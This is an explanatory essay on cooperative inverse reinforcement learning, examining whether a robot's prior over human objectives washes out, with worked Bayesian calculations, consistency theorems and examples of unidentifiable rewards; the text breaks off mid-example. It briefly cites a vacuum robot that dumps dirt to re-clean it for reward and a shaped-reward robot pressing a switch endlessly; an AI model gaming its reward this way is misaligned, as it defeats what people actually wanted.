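# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: does a robot's initial estimate of human objectives wash out?

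## What is the game, and what does it mean for a prior to wash out?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, is a mathematical model of a person and a robot (here, any AI system) pursuing the same objective, which only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes it as a formal version of the value alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an autonomous system to pursue what people actually want. People misstate their objectives. In one textbook example, a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. In CIRL, the robot starts out unsure of the objective, instead of having it written in, and treats what the person does as evidence about it.

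A robot that is unsure what a person wants starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the objectives the person might have. Somebody has to choose that distribution before the robot has watched the person do anything. A bad choice may do lasting damage, or the damage may be temporary because the prior "washes out", meaning that accumulating evidence outweighs it. Whether it washes out depends on the rules of the game, on how the robot interprets behaviour, and on what exactly is supposed to wash out.

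Newer papers call the model an assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a paper on solving such games at scale, traces it to the CIRL paper and to earlier work by Fern and colleagues (2014) on "hidden-goal" problems. Fern and colleagues treated the human as part of the robot's environment, whereas in CIRL the human is a player who can take the robot into account when planning.

### Learning an objective from behaviour

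Reinforcement learning takes a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the older technique in the name, takes the behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it. The answer is rarely unique, because a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call this degeneracy, and they used heuristics to choose among the candidates. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead assigned probabilities to the candidates, so they needed a prior.

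Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had two objections to using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for alignment. First, a robot that watches someone's morning routine and infers that coffee is rewarding might end up wanting coffee itself, when it should want the person to have some. Second, IRL assumes that the person acts efficiently, as if alone, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. In their game, the robot's fixed aim is to maximize the human's reward, and the human has a reason to care what the robot learns.

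### The rules

Formally, a CIRL game is a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs. "Markov" means that the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the players' present actions. The game has these parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in;
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the players take those actions;
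- Θ, the set of possible objectives, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward that both players receive if the objective is θ;
- P₀(s₀, θ), a probability distribution over the first state and the objective together;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks the weight of a reward with every step of delay.

The prior is part of P₀, the joint distribution over the first state s₀ and the objective θ. The first state can therefore be evidence about the objective, so Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, start the robot's belief at the distribution of θ conditional on s₀.

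*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a kitchen as its example. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes) and cannot tell the robot which. A draw from P₀ sets the starting state and the recipe, and only the human sees the recipe. In each round, both players see what is on the counter, each prepares one unit of an ingredient or nothing, and each sees what the other did. Both receive the same reward, which is 1 if they have completed the right dish and 0 otherwise, and the next round begins from the new state. If the human prepares a tomato, the robot shifts its belief toward soup, because a sandwich needs no tomatoes, and can prepare the second tomato itself.

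In the original game, the players move at the same time. Lazarski and Fisac let the human go first within each round so that the robot can respond immediately.

The human knows θ from the start, but the robot does not. (Real people often don't know their own objectives so well.) θ stays the same throughout. Both players know P₀, so the human can work out what the robot currently believes. The robot never observes its reward; Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define its policy as a function of past states and actions alone. This restriction matters because in many games a robot that could observe its reward could solve for θ after a move or two, which would make its prior irrelevant.

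A recent variant of the game shows that these choices matter. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), the human's preference can change from round to round, and the assistant sees the reward it has just earned. The paper's algorithms need no prior over objectives. For any sequence of preferences fixed in advance, they earn in the long run at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. But the assistant learns how to respond to each human action, and has no lasting objective to discover. The original game does have a lasting objective, and the human's behaviour is the only evidence of it.

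### How the robot updates

The robot learns by Bayes' rule. Write b(θ) for the probability it gives to objective θ before the human moves. If the human then takes action a in state s, the new probability is

b′(θ) = π(a | s, θ) · b(θ) / Σ π(a | s, θ̃) · b(θ̃)

where the sum runs over every objective θ̃ in Θ. The term π(a | s, θ) is the human model, the robot's assumption about how likely each action is under each objective. Nothing about the world's response appears in the formula. T does not depend on θ, so it contributes the same factor above and below the line, a cancellation that *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses.

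With only two objectives, the rule is easiest to read in odds. If the human's choices depend only on the state and the objective, the odds after ten observed actions are the starting odds multiplied by ten likelihood ratios, one for each action. Each ratio is the probability of the action under one objective divided by its probability under the other. The prior always remains as one factor in this product, and it washes out if the other factors come to outweigh it. A prior of exactly zero can never wash out, because the product stays zero whatever the human does.

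Those other factors all come from the human model, and the usual choice for it is Boltzmann rationality:

π(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ))

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward the human can expect under objective θ from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. β measures how reliably the human picks good actions. At β = 0, every action is equally likely under every objective, so observing the human never changes the robot's prior. As β grows, the modelled human gets closer to always choosing the best action. Ramachandran and Amir based their method on this likelihood. Other models of the human use the same rule with different likelihoods.

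In a full CIRL game the human model is harder to write down than in IRL, because the human knows that the robot is watching and may act partly to teach it. Lazarski and Fisac stress that how much the human's action changes the robot's belief therefore depends on the human's whole policy, which may depend on what the robot believed beforehand.

### What the robot has to remember

A team whose members see different things faces a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, and general algorithms for finding the best policies in these problems take doubly exponential time. CIRL games are easier because little in them is private. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow a construction in which an imaginary coordinator sees everything the players both see and gives each an instruction before every move. The robot's instruction is an action, and the human's is a small table that gives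 an action for each possible θ, such as "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". The coordinator can therefore instruct the human without knowing θ.

The coordinator's task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the state. Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper shows that this POMDP has only |S| · |Θ| hidden states and that, for any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward. The best plan in a POMDP depends on the past only through the decision-maker's current belief. The coordinator and the robot have the same belief about θ because both beliefs are based on the same observations. Therefore, some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior (Corollary 1).

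The reduced problem can still be large, because the coordinator has to choose an action for the robot and a table that gives the human's action for each possible objective. In the kitchen, with two recipes and four options for each player, there are 4² · 4 = 64 combinations; with ten recipes, there would be more than four million. Malik and colleagues cut this to the robot's four actions by noticing that a human who knows everything will pick her best reply to the robot's plan, so the coordinator doesn't need to search over tables.

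Corollary 1 implies that the prior can affect the robot's behaviour only through the posterior. Once the robot has its posterior, it can forget the history, but the prior remains a factor in that posterior. Two robots with the same posterior in the same state can follow the same optimal policy, however different their priors were. (If several optimal policy pairs exist, the human and robot must also settle on the same pair, a problem left for future work.)

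Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a game with two phases. The players take turns in a learning phase, and then the robot acts alone and receives no further evidence. According to their Theorem 2, the robot needs only the mean of its posterior in the second phase, because its best policy is the one that would be best if θ equalled that mean. The argument comes from Ramachandran and Amir. The value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards in the various states. The weights depend on how often the policy visits each state, with later visits discounted, and not on the rewards themselves. Averaging over uncertain rewards therefore gives the same weighted sum of the average rewards, so the policy that is best for the average reward function is also best in expectation. Using the average θ in place of the average reward function requires a reward that is linear in θ. While the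 robot can still learn, the mean is not enough, because the spread of its belief affects how much a further observation is worth.

In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human can make two items, and the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if θ is in the middle third, and two paperclips otherwise. If a robot with a uniform prior sees the human make two staples, its posterior is uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. At that mean, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes staples.

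This result barely depends on the prior being uniform. Staples are the best choice whenever the posterior mean is below 4/9, and after seeing the human make two staples, any robot whose prior gave the lowest third some weight has a mean below 1/3. A single human action has therefore removed the prior's influence on what the robot does, although the relative probabilities within the lowest third are exactly what they were before. Whether the prior has washed out depends on whether the question is about the robot's actions or its beliefs.

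### Agreement, truth and conduct

In the philosophical literature, washing out usually means that agents with different priors come to agree. *Essays on Learning and Induction*, a thesis on Bayesian learning, uses the phrase for the merging of two agents' posteriors as they share more evidence. The central result is a theorem that Blackwell and Dubins published in 1962. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) explains the idea as repeated use of Bayes' rule bringing agents into agreement if their initial opinions were compatible. Roughly, opinions are compatible if neither agent gives probability zero to an event that the other thinks possible.

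Priors with the same support are not quite enough to make robots in a CIRL game converge. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) points out that merging results require some shared assumptions about the process that generates the observations. Two robots with different models of how the human behaves may interpret the same behaviour differently indefinitely. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem also covers only the merging of forecasts of future observations, so two robots could make the same predictions about everything the human does and still disagree about why she does it.

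The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two reasons for caution even where the conditions hold. First, such theorems show that the agents must be certain they will come to agree, which doesn't guarantee that they will. Second, agreement may take too long to help anybody.

Agreement is also of little use if both parties are wrong. Robots that share a faulty human model can agree on an objective nobody has. A more demanding property, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as self-correction, requires the probability of the true hypothesis to eventually become high and stay high as evidence accumulates without end. If robots with different priors all converge on the truth in this way, they also converge on one another, but the reverse does not hold.

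The robot's actions are what affect the human, however, and they can stop depending on the prior long before its beliefs do. Consider a version of the office-supplies example with two possible objectives, in which the human values either only paperclips or only staples. Let b be the robot's probability that the human values paperclips. Then 90 paperclips are worth 90b in expectation, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − b), and 50 of each are worth 50 regardless of b. The robot makes staples if b is below 4/9, the mixture if b is between 4/9 and 5/9, and paperclips if b is above 5/9.

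Suppose three robots have different priors, and a human who wants paperclips makes two on each of two occasions before the robots start work. Under a Boltzmann model with β = 1, each choice multiplies the odds in favour of paperclips by e², about 7.4. The table gives each robot's belief in paperclips, and what it would make if it stopped learning at that point.

| | Before any observation | After one | After two |
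|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0.50, 50 of each | 0.88, 90 paperclips | 0.98, 90 paperclips |
| Robot B | 0.20, 90 staples | 0.65, 90 paperclips | 0.93, 90 paperclips |
| Robot C | 0.05, 90 staples | 0.28, 90 staples | 0.74, 90 paperclips |

After two observations, all three robots take the same correct action, although A is nearly certain and C still gives staples a probability of about one in four. B and C also acted alike at the outset, when both would have made 90 staples for a person who has no use for them, so robots that follow the same policy are not necessarily following a correct one.

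The expected payoff of any fixed action, plotted against the robot's belief, is a straight line (or a flat surface when there are more than two possible objectives), and the robot picks the action whose line is highest at its current belief. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes this for decisions under uncertainty in general, and Malik and colleagues use the same linearity for plans with many steps. When there are finitely many actions, any action that is strictly best at one belief is best over a whole range of beliefs. In Lazarski and Fisac's task, where a human and a robot stack blocks into one of two shapes, the boundary between the robot's two moves is at a belief of one half, so the robot places the same block whether it is 51 or 99 per cent sure of a shape.

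Close to a boundary, however, robots with nearly the same belief can act differently. In the office-supplies game, a robot with a belief of 0.55 makes the mixture, while one with a belief of 0.56 makes paperclips. Judged by the robots' own beliefs, the two choices differ little in value. At a belief of 0.56, the paperclips have an expected value of 50.4 and the mixture 50.

The agreement in conduct shown in the table holds only for the options on offer. Suppose someone improves the robots' machinery so that the mixed run yields 70 of each item. Making only paperclips is then the best choice only for a robot whose belief is above 7/9, or about 0.78. Robots A and B still make 90 paperclips, but C, at 0.74, switches to the mixture, so the human gets 70 useful items instead of 90. C's belief is the same as before, but its prior of 0.05 had stopped affecting its behaviour and now does so again.

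Hadfield-Menell and colleagues end their paper hoping for more than agreement in conduct. They write that people should design machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along", rather than put a specific purpose into them. Their theorems concern how to compute a good pair of policies, how to act on a belief, and why a human should not always behave as if alone, but none proves convergence. That would require the robot's belief to reach the truth, or at least its policy to become the right one for the true objective, whatever prior its designers gave it.

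## How quickly does evidence from behaviour overturn an initial belief?

Bayes' rule multiplies odds, so on a logarithmic scale it adds. Suppose the robot is weighing the human's true objective θ* against a single rival θ′, and has watched her choose actions a₁ to aₙ in states s₁ to sₙ. Its log-odds are then

log [bₙ(θ*) / bₙ(θ′)] = log [b₀(θ*) / b₀(θ′)] + Σ log [π(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ*) / π(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ′)]

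The first term on the right is the prior's contribution. The sum contains one log-likelihood ratio for each action, which is positive if the action is more likely under θ* than under θ′ and negative if it is less likely.

If the human really acts as the model predicts for θ*, each term of the sum has an average value of

D = Σ π(a | s, θ*) · log [π(a | s, θ*) / π(a | s, θ′)]

where the sum runs over the actions open to her. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two predictions. It is never negative, and it is zero only when both objectives give every action the same probability. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. The robot therefore needs roughly log(prior odds against the truth) / D observations to reach even odds. A bad prior costs a delay, and the delay grows only with the logarithm of the odds.

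### A worked example

Suppose the human repeatedly chooses between two options, A and B. She picks A 80 per cent of the time if θ* is her objective, and 50 per cent of the time if the rival is. Each choice of A multiplies the odds on θ* by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which adds 0.470 nats to the log-odds. Each choice of B multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which subtracts 0.916 nats. If θ* is her objective, the log-odds rise by an average of 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916, or about 0.193 nats per observation.

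A robot that starts with odds of 1 to 999 on the true objective needs 6.91 nats of evidence to reach even odds, which takes about 36 observations. Reaching 99 per cent confidence takes another 4.60 nats, or about 24 more observations. If its prior for the true objective were one in a million, roughly a thousand times lower, it would reach even odds after about 72 observations, only twice as many as when starting from 1 to 999.

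The quality of the evidence matters much more than the prior. The table fixes the probability of the informative choice at 50 per cent under the rival objective and varies it under the human's true objective.

| Telling choices under θ* | Nats per observation | Observations to even odds, from 1 to 999 | From one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.495 | 14 | 28 |
| 80% | 0.193 | 36 | 72 |
| 67% | 0.057 | 122 | 244 |
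| 55% | 0.005 | about 1,380 | about 2,760 |

In the Boltzmann model, halving β produces the drop from 80 to 67 per cent and more than triples the delay. The direction of the mistake also matters a little, because KL divergence is not symmetric. If the rival were the true objective and the prior were 999 to 1 against it, each observation would yield 0.223 nats, and reaching even odds would take about 31 observations.

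These figures are averages, and individual runs vary widely. After 36 observations, the robot assigns θ* a probability of 58 per cent if the human has made 29 telling choices, but only 25 per cent if the human has made 28. The probability is 2 per cent with 26 telling choices and 96 per cent with 31, and neither count is unusual. After 60 observations, the robot still considers the rival more likely in about one run in eight.

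The robot changes its behaviour well before it is nearly certain of the human's objective. In the two-objective office-supplies game, with evidence of this quality and prior odds of 1 to 999 on paperclips, the average robot switches from staples to the mixture at about the 35th observation and to paperclips at about the 37th. It becomes 99 per cent sure about 23 observations later.

With many possible objectives, the same sum is computed separately for each rival, and the rival with the smallest divergence takes longest to rule out. A related limit applies to learning which policy is best. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers a learner that explores an unknown environment and keeps a posterior over how that environment works. The posterior probability that the truly optimal policy is not optimal can shrink exponentially,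 but in the long run no exploration strategy makes it shrink faster than a rate fixed by the environment. In CIRL, the robot is instead uncertain about what the human wants.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The estimate of 36 observations holds only under four conditions:

- The prior gives the true objective some probability, since a prior of zero never washes out.
- The true objective is identifiable. A rival that predicts the same behaviour has a divergence of zero, so the odds against it never move.
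- The human model is correct. If the human acts with other probabilities than the ones in the model, the sum may grow more slowly, or in the wrong direction.
- Informative observations keep coming. The divergences of successive observations have to add up without limit.

A robot can observe forever and still fail the last condition. Suppose that in the example each choice carries half as much information as the one before, perhaps because the human's tasks become more routine. The total evidence then approaches 0.386 nats, enough on average to move the odds from 1 in 999 to about 1 in 680. In a CIRL game, some observations can be much more informative than others, because the states change and the human may respond to the robot's actions. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) examines observations that are independent but come from different distributions, and gives a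 case in which the usual convergence theorem fails. The theorem holds again under an assumption about the fixed points at which the observations are taken. For a robot, those points would be the situations in which it sees the human choose.

Some proofs about learning agents assume that the agent's history contains enough information to identify the true environment. For example, the lemma on posterior convergence in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) assumes that some estimator recovers the true environment from that history.

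A mistaken robot may also see little reason to look for more evidence. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that exploration bonuses based on information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty, fall to zero as an agent becomes certain about its environment. But the agent may be certain of something false. At odds of 1 to 999, the robot in the example expects to gain only about 0.0002 nats of information from the next choice, because it is almost certain that the rival is correct, although that choice will move its log-odds toward the truth by 0.193 nats on average.

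### The theorems

A robot usually considers a continuum of objectives, such as every possible set of weights on a list of features. No single objective then has a positive prior probability, so the two-way calculation needs replacing. Statisticians instead ask whether the posterior is consistent, meaning that the probability it gives to any neighbourhood of the truth tends to 1 as evidence accumulates.

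Joseph Doob published the oldest general answer in 1949, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a complete proof. The theorem assumes independent observations from one fixed distribution, a different distribution for each parameter value, and a technical condition (measurability). Under these assumptions, the posterior is consistent for every true parameter in some set to which the prior gives probability 1.

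The proof relies on the fact that a Bayesian robot cannot expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. Its current posterior equals the average of its possible next posteriors, weighted by how likely it thinks each observation is. A sequence with this property is a martingale, and a bounded martingale converges. The posterior converges to the truth because unlimited data reveal how often every outcome occurs, and under identifiability those frequencies determine the parameter. *how should ais update a prior over human preferences*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, calls the property conservation of expected evidence and argues that an optimal policy in a CIRL game must respect it, so a robot cannot do better by manipulating what it learns.

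Critics of Doob's theorem have focused on its exceptions. If the prior puts all its weight on one point, the theorem still applies, but consistency fails everywhere else. Miller replies that a sensible prior leaves few exceptions. With a finite list of objectives, no objective with positive prior probability is an exception, because a set of prior probability 1 must contain every such objective. With finitely many continuous weights and a prior density that is positive everywhere, the exceptions have zero volume, although the theorem does not establish consistency for any particular set of weights.

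The prior in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' navigation experiment is of this benign kind because it is uniform over weights between −1 and 1. But their robot observes only one trajectory, which starts in the middle of the map and lasts half of a finite game. Doob's theorem applies only in the limit of infinitely many independent observations.

Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 theorem removes the uncertainty about exceptions by placing stronger conditions on the prior. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2016) states that the prior must give positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of the truth, meaning the set of hypotheses whose KL divergence from the truth is less than δ, for every δ above zero. There must also be statistical tests that separate the truth from everything outside a given neighbourhood, with error rates that tend to zero. The posterior is then consistent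 at that truth. Roughly, hypotheses within δ of the truth lose at most δ nats of log-likelihood per observation on average, relative to the truth, while distant ones lose more, so the posterior eventually concentrates near the truth even if the prior weight there is tiny. Kleijn gives an example in which the posterior is consistent although no prior could meet the KL condition, so that condition is not necessary.

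Doob and Schwartz both assume independent observations, which suits a human who repeats a task better than one who reacts to the robot. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem on merging opinions doesn't need that assumption. It requires absolute continuity, which means that the robot must give some probability to every event whose true probability is above zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets out the result: the largest difference between the robot's forecast and the true probability of any future event then tends to zero almost surely.

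Absolute continuity holds automatically when the robot has a correct human model and a finite list of objectives that includes the truth, but it can fail with a continuum of possibilities. Suppose the human makes the telling choice 80 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion. Her long-run frequency will be exactly 80 per cent, and a robot with a uniform prior over frequencies gives that exact value probability zero. The robot will still learn the frequency to any desired precision and predict her next choice ever more accurately, but its forecasts of the whole infinite future will never merge with the truth. A better proof would not remove this limit, because *Merging and testing opinions* shows that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging.

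*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) gives a betting version of the theorem, with an explicit strategy for a gambler who bets against two forecasters. Unless their forecasts converge, the gambler discredits at least one of them by winning bets against that forecaster.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes the shape of the posterior as it converges on the truth. According to *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010), if the model is regular and the prior density is positive and continuous, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the data most probable. Its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, and the prior's influence disappears to first order.

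A calculation shows what "to first order" means. Suppose two robots are estimating how often the human makes the telling choice. One starts with a uniform prior, as if it had seen one telling choice and one other. The second starts as if it had seen two telling choices and eight others. After 100 choices, 80 of them telling, their estimates are 0.794 and 0.745. The gap of 0.049 is wider than the standard deviation of either posterior, which is about 0.04. After 10,000 choices in the same proportion, the gap has fallen to 0.0005 and the standard deviation to 0.004. The prior's effect shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of choices, and the remaining uncertainty shrinks like 1/√n, so the prior's effect eventually becomes small compared with the remaining uncertainty.

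How quickly the approximation becomes accurate depends on the number of unknowns. In a simulation reported in *Semiparametric posterior limits* (2013), several hundred to several thousand independent observations were enough. *A Bernstein-von Mises Theorem for Generalized Fiducial Distributions* (2024) describes recent bounds that require the number of observations to be much larger than the square of the number of parameters. A robot estimating a separate reward for each square of a ten-by-ten grid has 100 parameters, so those bounds would require far more than 10,000 observations.

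### Richer spaces of objectives

A designer who worries about leaving out the true objective may prefer a prior over all reward functions in a very general class, with no fixed number of parameters. Full support is then not enough to guarantee consistency. The set of exceptions to Doob's theorem, negligible in finite dimensions, can be very large. David Freedman proved that the combinations of truth and prior for which the posterior is consistent are rare in a topological sense. Kleijn takes this to mean only that the prior must satisfy a further condition, and Schwartz had already found one.

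Persi Diaconis and Freedman's best-known counterexample, from 1986, involves priors that look harmless. *The semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorem for models with symmetric error* (2015) describes a version in which the goal is to estimate the centre of a symmetric error distribution. The centre has a standard normal prior, and the shape of the errors has a symmetrized Dirichlet process prior (a standard prior over whole distributions) built around a Cauchy distribution. The posterior can still fail to find the centre. Statisticians had previously believed that all but a few abnormal priors work well.

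*A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) describes a much simpler failure. An analyst wants to learn an unknown continuous distribution and starts from a guess, H. A Dirichlet process prior combines H with a number α, which measures how many observations the guess is worth. The analyst doesn't know how far to trust the guess, so they put a prior on α too and infer it from the data. But a Dirichlet process generates only discrete distributions, in which values repeat, and continuous data contain no repeats. The absence of repeats counts as evidence that α is large, so the analyst trusts the guess more and more as the data accumulate.

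What the posterior converges to depends on the tail of the prior on α. With a half-normal prior, which has a light tail, it converges to the truth. With a half-Cauchy prior, which has a heavy tail, it converges to the guess H, however wrong H is. With an exponential prior, it converges to a fixed mixture of the two. By Linero's equation for the mixture, if α has a mean of about 3.3, the guess keeps half the weight however much data arrives, even though it was assumed to be worth only about three observations on average. Linero once reviewed the work of an analyst who made this mistake while trying to express ignorance about the weight of a prior guess.

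It isn't clear how often such failures would affect a robot that learns from people's choices. Some earlier systems do put nonparametric priors on rewards, and *KD-BIRL*, a method discussed below, lists examples. The nearest well-studied problem is binary regression, in which the probability of a yes depends on the circumstances in some unknown way. *Consistency of Bayes estimators of a binary regression function* proves consistency for priors that cover the KL neighbourhoods of the truth and are not too diffuse, since a diffuse prior can overfit. *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* suggests that a related family of priors may be inconsistent only when every answer is a fair coin flip. Adding prior weight on that case would fix the problem there but could destroy consistency elsewhere.

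### From beliefs to policies and rewards

If beliefs converge, decisions should too, and a recent theorem proves a version of this for control problems. *Stochastic Optimal Control with Side Information and Bayesian Learning* (Milz, Shapiro and Zhou, 2026) considers a decision-maker who knows the costs but not the distribution of some random influence, such as a shop that must order stock without knowing how demand varies with the season. The decision-maker updates a posterior using past demand and plans as if the posterior's average prediction were correct.

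The value function, the best achievable cost from each starting point, provably converges uniformly to the true one under assumptions close to the four conditions above: a compact, finite-dimensional set of parameters, a prior density with positive upper and lower bounds, a correct and identifiable model, and a context (the season, say) that keeps returning to all its possible values. The proof also requires conditions on the smoothness and size of the likelihood.

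In the proof, the posterior density of parameters that fit clearly worse than the best decays exponentially with the number of observations. The prior affects the bound only through a constant, the square of the ratio between its highest and lowest density, so the extra delay from an uneven prior is again logarithmic in that ratio. Prediction errors carry over into the value function, multiplied by up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99. This factor is fixed, so the error in value still goes to zero. If there are finitely many actions and one is strictly best in a given state, a planner whose value estimates converge in this way will eventually choose it.

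However, Milz and colleagues exclude the feature that makes CIRL a game. They set aside problems in which acting and learning affect each other, so customers' demand doesn't depend on what the shop orders. The closest counterpart in CIRL is the two-phase game, although the unknown there is the reward.

Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, proved what they describe as the first guarantee of posterior convergence in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Their method, kernel density Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, estimates the human model from training tasks in which experts acted on known rewards, rather than assuming a Boltzmann human. It gives more weight to examples that resemble the behaviour and reward under consideration. The theorem assumes that the possible rewards form a compact, finite-dimensional set and that the prior gives positive probability to every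 KL neighbourhood of the true reward, as in Schwartz's condition. It also requires the numbers of training examples and demonstrations of the new task to grow without limit, and the training rewards to cover the space well enough. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

The need for training examples seriously limits a robot in a CIRL game, because they must come from people whose objectives somebody already knows. Where such examples exist, they can speed up learning. In a simulation of sepsis treatment with fewer than 1,000 demonstrations of the new task, policies based on KD-BIRL's posterior lost no more reward than those of another method, and often less, even when the other method used the same training tasks to form an informative prior. This suggests that side information may help more in the human model than in the prior, although the two methods also differ in how they compute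 the posterior.

Mandyam and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they make the same behaviour equally likely. They prove that the posterior concentrates on rewards whose predictions are arbitrarily close to those of the true reward, but they don't claim that it finds the true reward itself. In one of their experiments, on a five-by-five grid with the reward in one corner, the posterior mean assigned wrong values to some squares but still directed an agent to the correct corner. When two rewards predict exactly the same behaviour, their likelihood ratio is always 1, so observing behaviour doesn't change their relative probabilities from those in the prior.

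## What if several objectives explain the same behaviour?

The proof that the ratio never moves takes two lines. Suppose that objectives θ₁ and θ₂ give every action the same probability in every state where the robot observes the human. Then after n observations

bₙ(θ₁) / bₙ(θ₂) = [b₀(θ₁) / b₀(θ₂)] · Π [π(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ₁) / π(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ₂)]

= b₀(θ₁) / b₀(θ₂)

because every factor in the product is 1. A cleverer method of inference would not help. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the failure is a property of the model and not of any particular estimator, since the data have the same distribution under both rewards.

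The rest of the prior can still wash out. Suppose the robot initially gives θ₁ a probability of 7 per cent and θ₂ 3 per cent, and splits the other 90 per cent among objectives that predict different behaviour. If θ₁ or θ₂ is the true objective, the evidence can eliminate the others, but the robot will then stay at 70 per cent for θ₁ and 30 per cent for θ₂ however long it watches.

*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) gives a more general formula for the posterior. The observer may also be unsure how a person turns a reward into a policy, so it has a prior over policies for each possible reward. The data affect the observer's beliefs about the reward only through those policies, so if two rewards have the same prior over policies, the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value too.

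### Changing the reward without changing the behaviour

Ng and Russell's simplest example is a constant reward. If everything is worth the same, every policy is optimal, including the one the human follows. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no series of experiments can rule out this explanation if the only test is whether the behaviour is optimal. A Bayesian robot can apply a stricter test. If the human's options are all worth the same to her, she presumably chooses at random, so each time she picks the same one of two options, she doubles the odds of an objective that makes that choice certain relative to the constant reward.

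Other ambiguities remain after the robot updates its estimate by Bayes' rule. If a human always picks the best action, multiplying her reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change what she does. Amin and Singh prove that this holds in every environment, and compare the choice of scale to counting in dollars or cents. For rewards that depend only on the state, these are the only changes that leave her behaviour the same in every environment.

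If the reward can also depend on the action and on the next state, there is a third kind of change, called potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state (zero for states where the task ends), and let

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a long discounted run, the extra terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This term is the same for every policy, so their ranking doesn't change. A Boltzmann-rational human's choice probabilities also stay the same, because shaping shifts the values of all actions in a given state equally.

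For example, let Φ be 4 while the kettle is on and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. Switching the kettle on adds 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to the reward. Leaving it on for a step subtracts 0.4, and the step on which it switches off subtracts 4. If the kettle is left on for one step, the discounted total is 3.6 − 0.36 − 3.24 = 0, so the human has no more reason to boil water than she had before.

This cancellation happens in every environment with the same discount factor, provided that the reward depends on the actual next state. In the CIRL game defined earlier, the reward depends only on the current state and the two actions, so a shaped version has to use the average of Φ over the next states, weighted by their probabilities in the old environment. The kettle bonus then becomes 3.6 for pressing the switch. This shaping is harmless and undetectable in the kitchen where the robot learned, because the switch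 works there, but it can be disastrous in another environment. In a new kitchen with a dead switch, the later penalties never come, so a robot with this reward would press the switch forever, for a total of 3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36.

### Two kitchens

A simpler ambiguity arises when two things the human might care about always occur together. Every morning in her old kitchen, the human chooses between ordinary coffee and herbal tea, and she usually takes the coffee. She may like the taste, or she may want the caffeine. Suppose the taste objective values any coffee at 1 and other drinks at 0, and the caffeine objective values any drink with caffeine at 1 and others at 0. In this kitchen, both give 1 to the coffee and 0 to the herbal tea, so they predict the same choices. A robot that starts at 70 per cent on taste and 30 per cent on caffeine is still at 70/30 after a thousand mornings. If it made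 the drinks on those mornings, it made the right one every time, so nobody had reason to worry about its prior.

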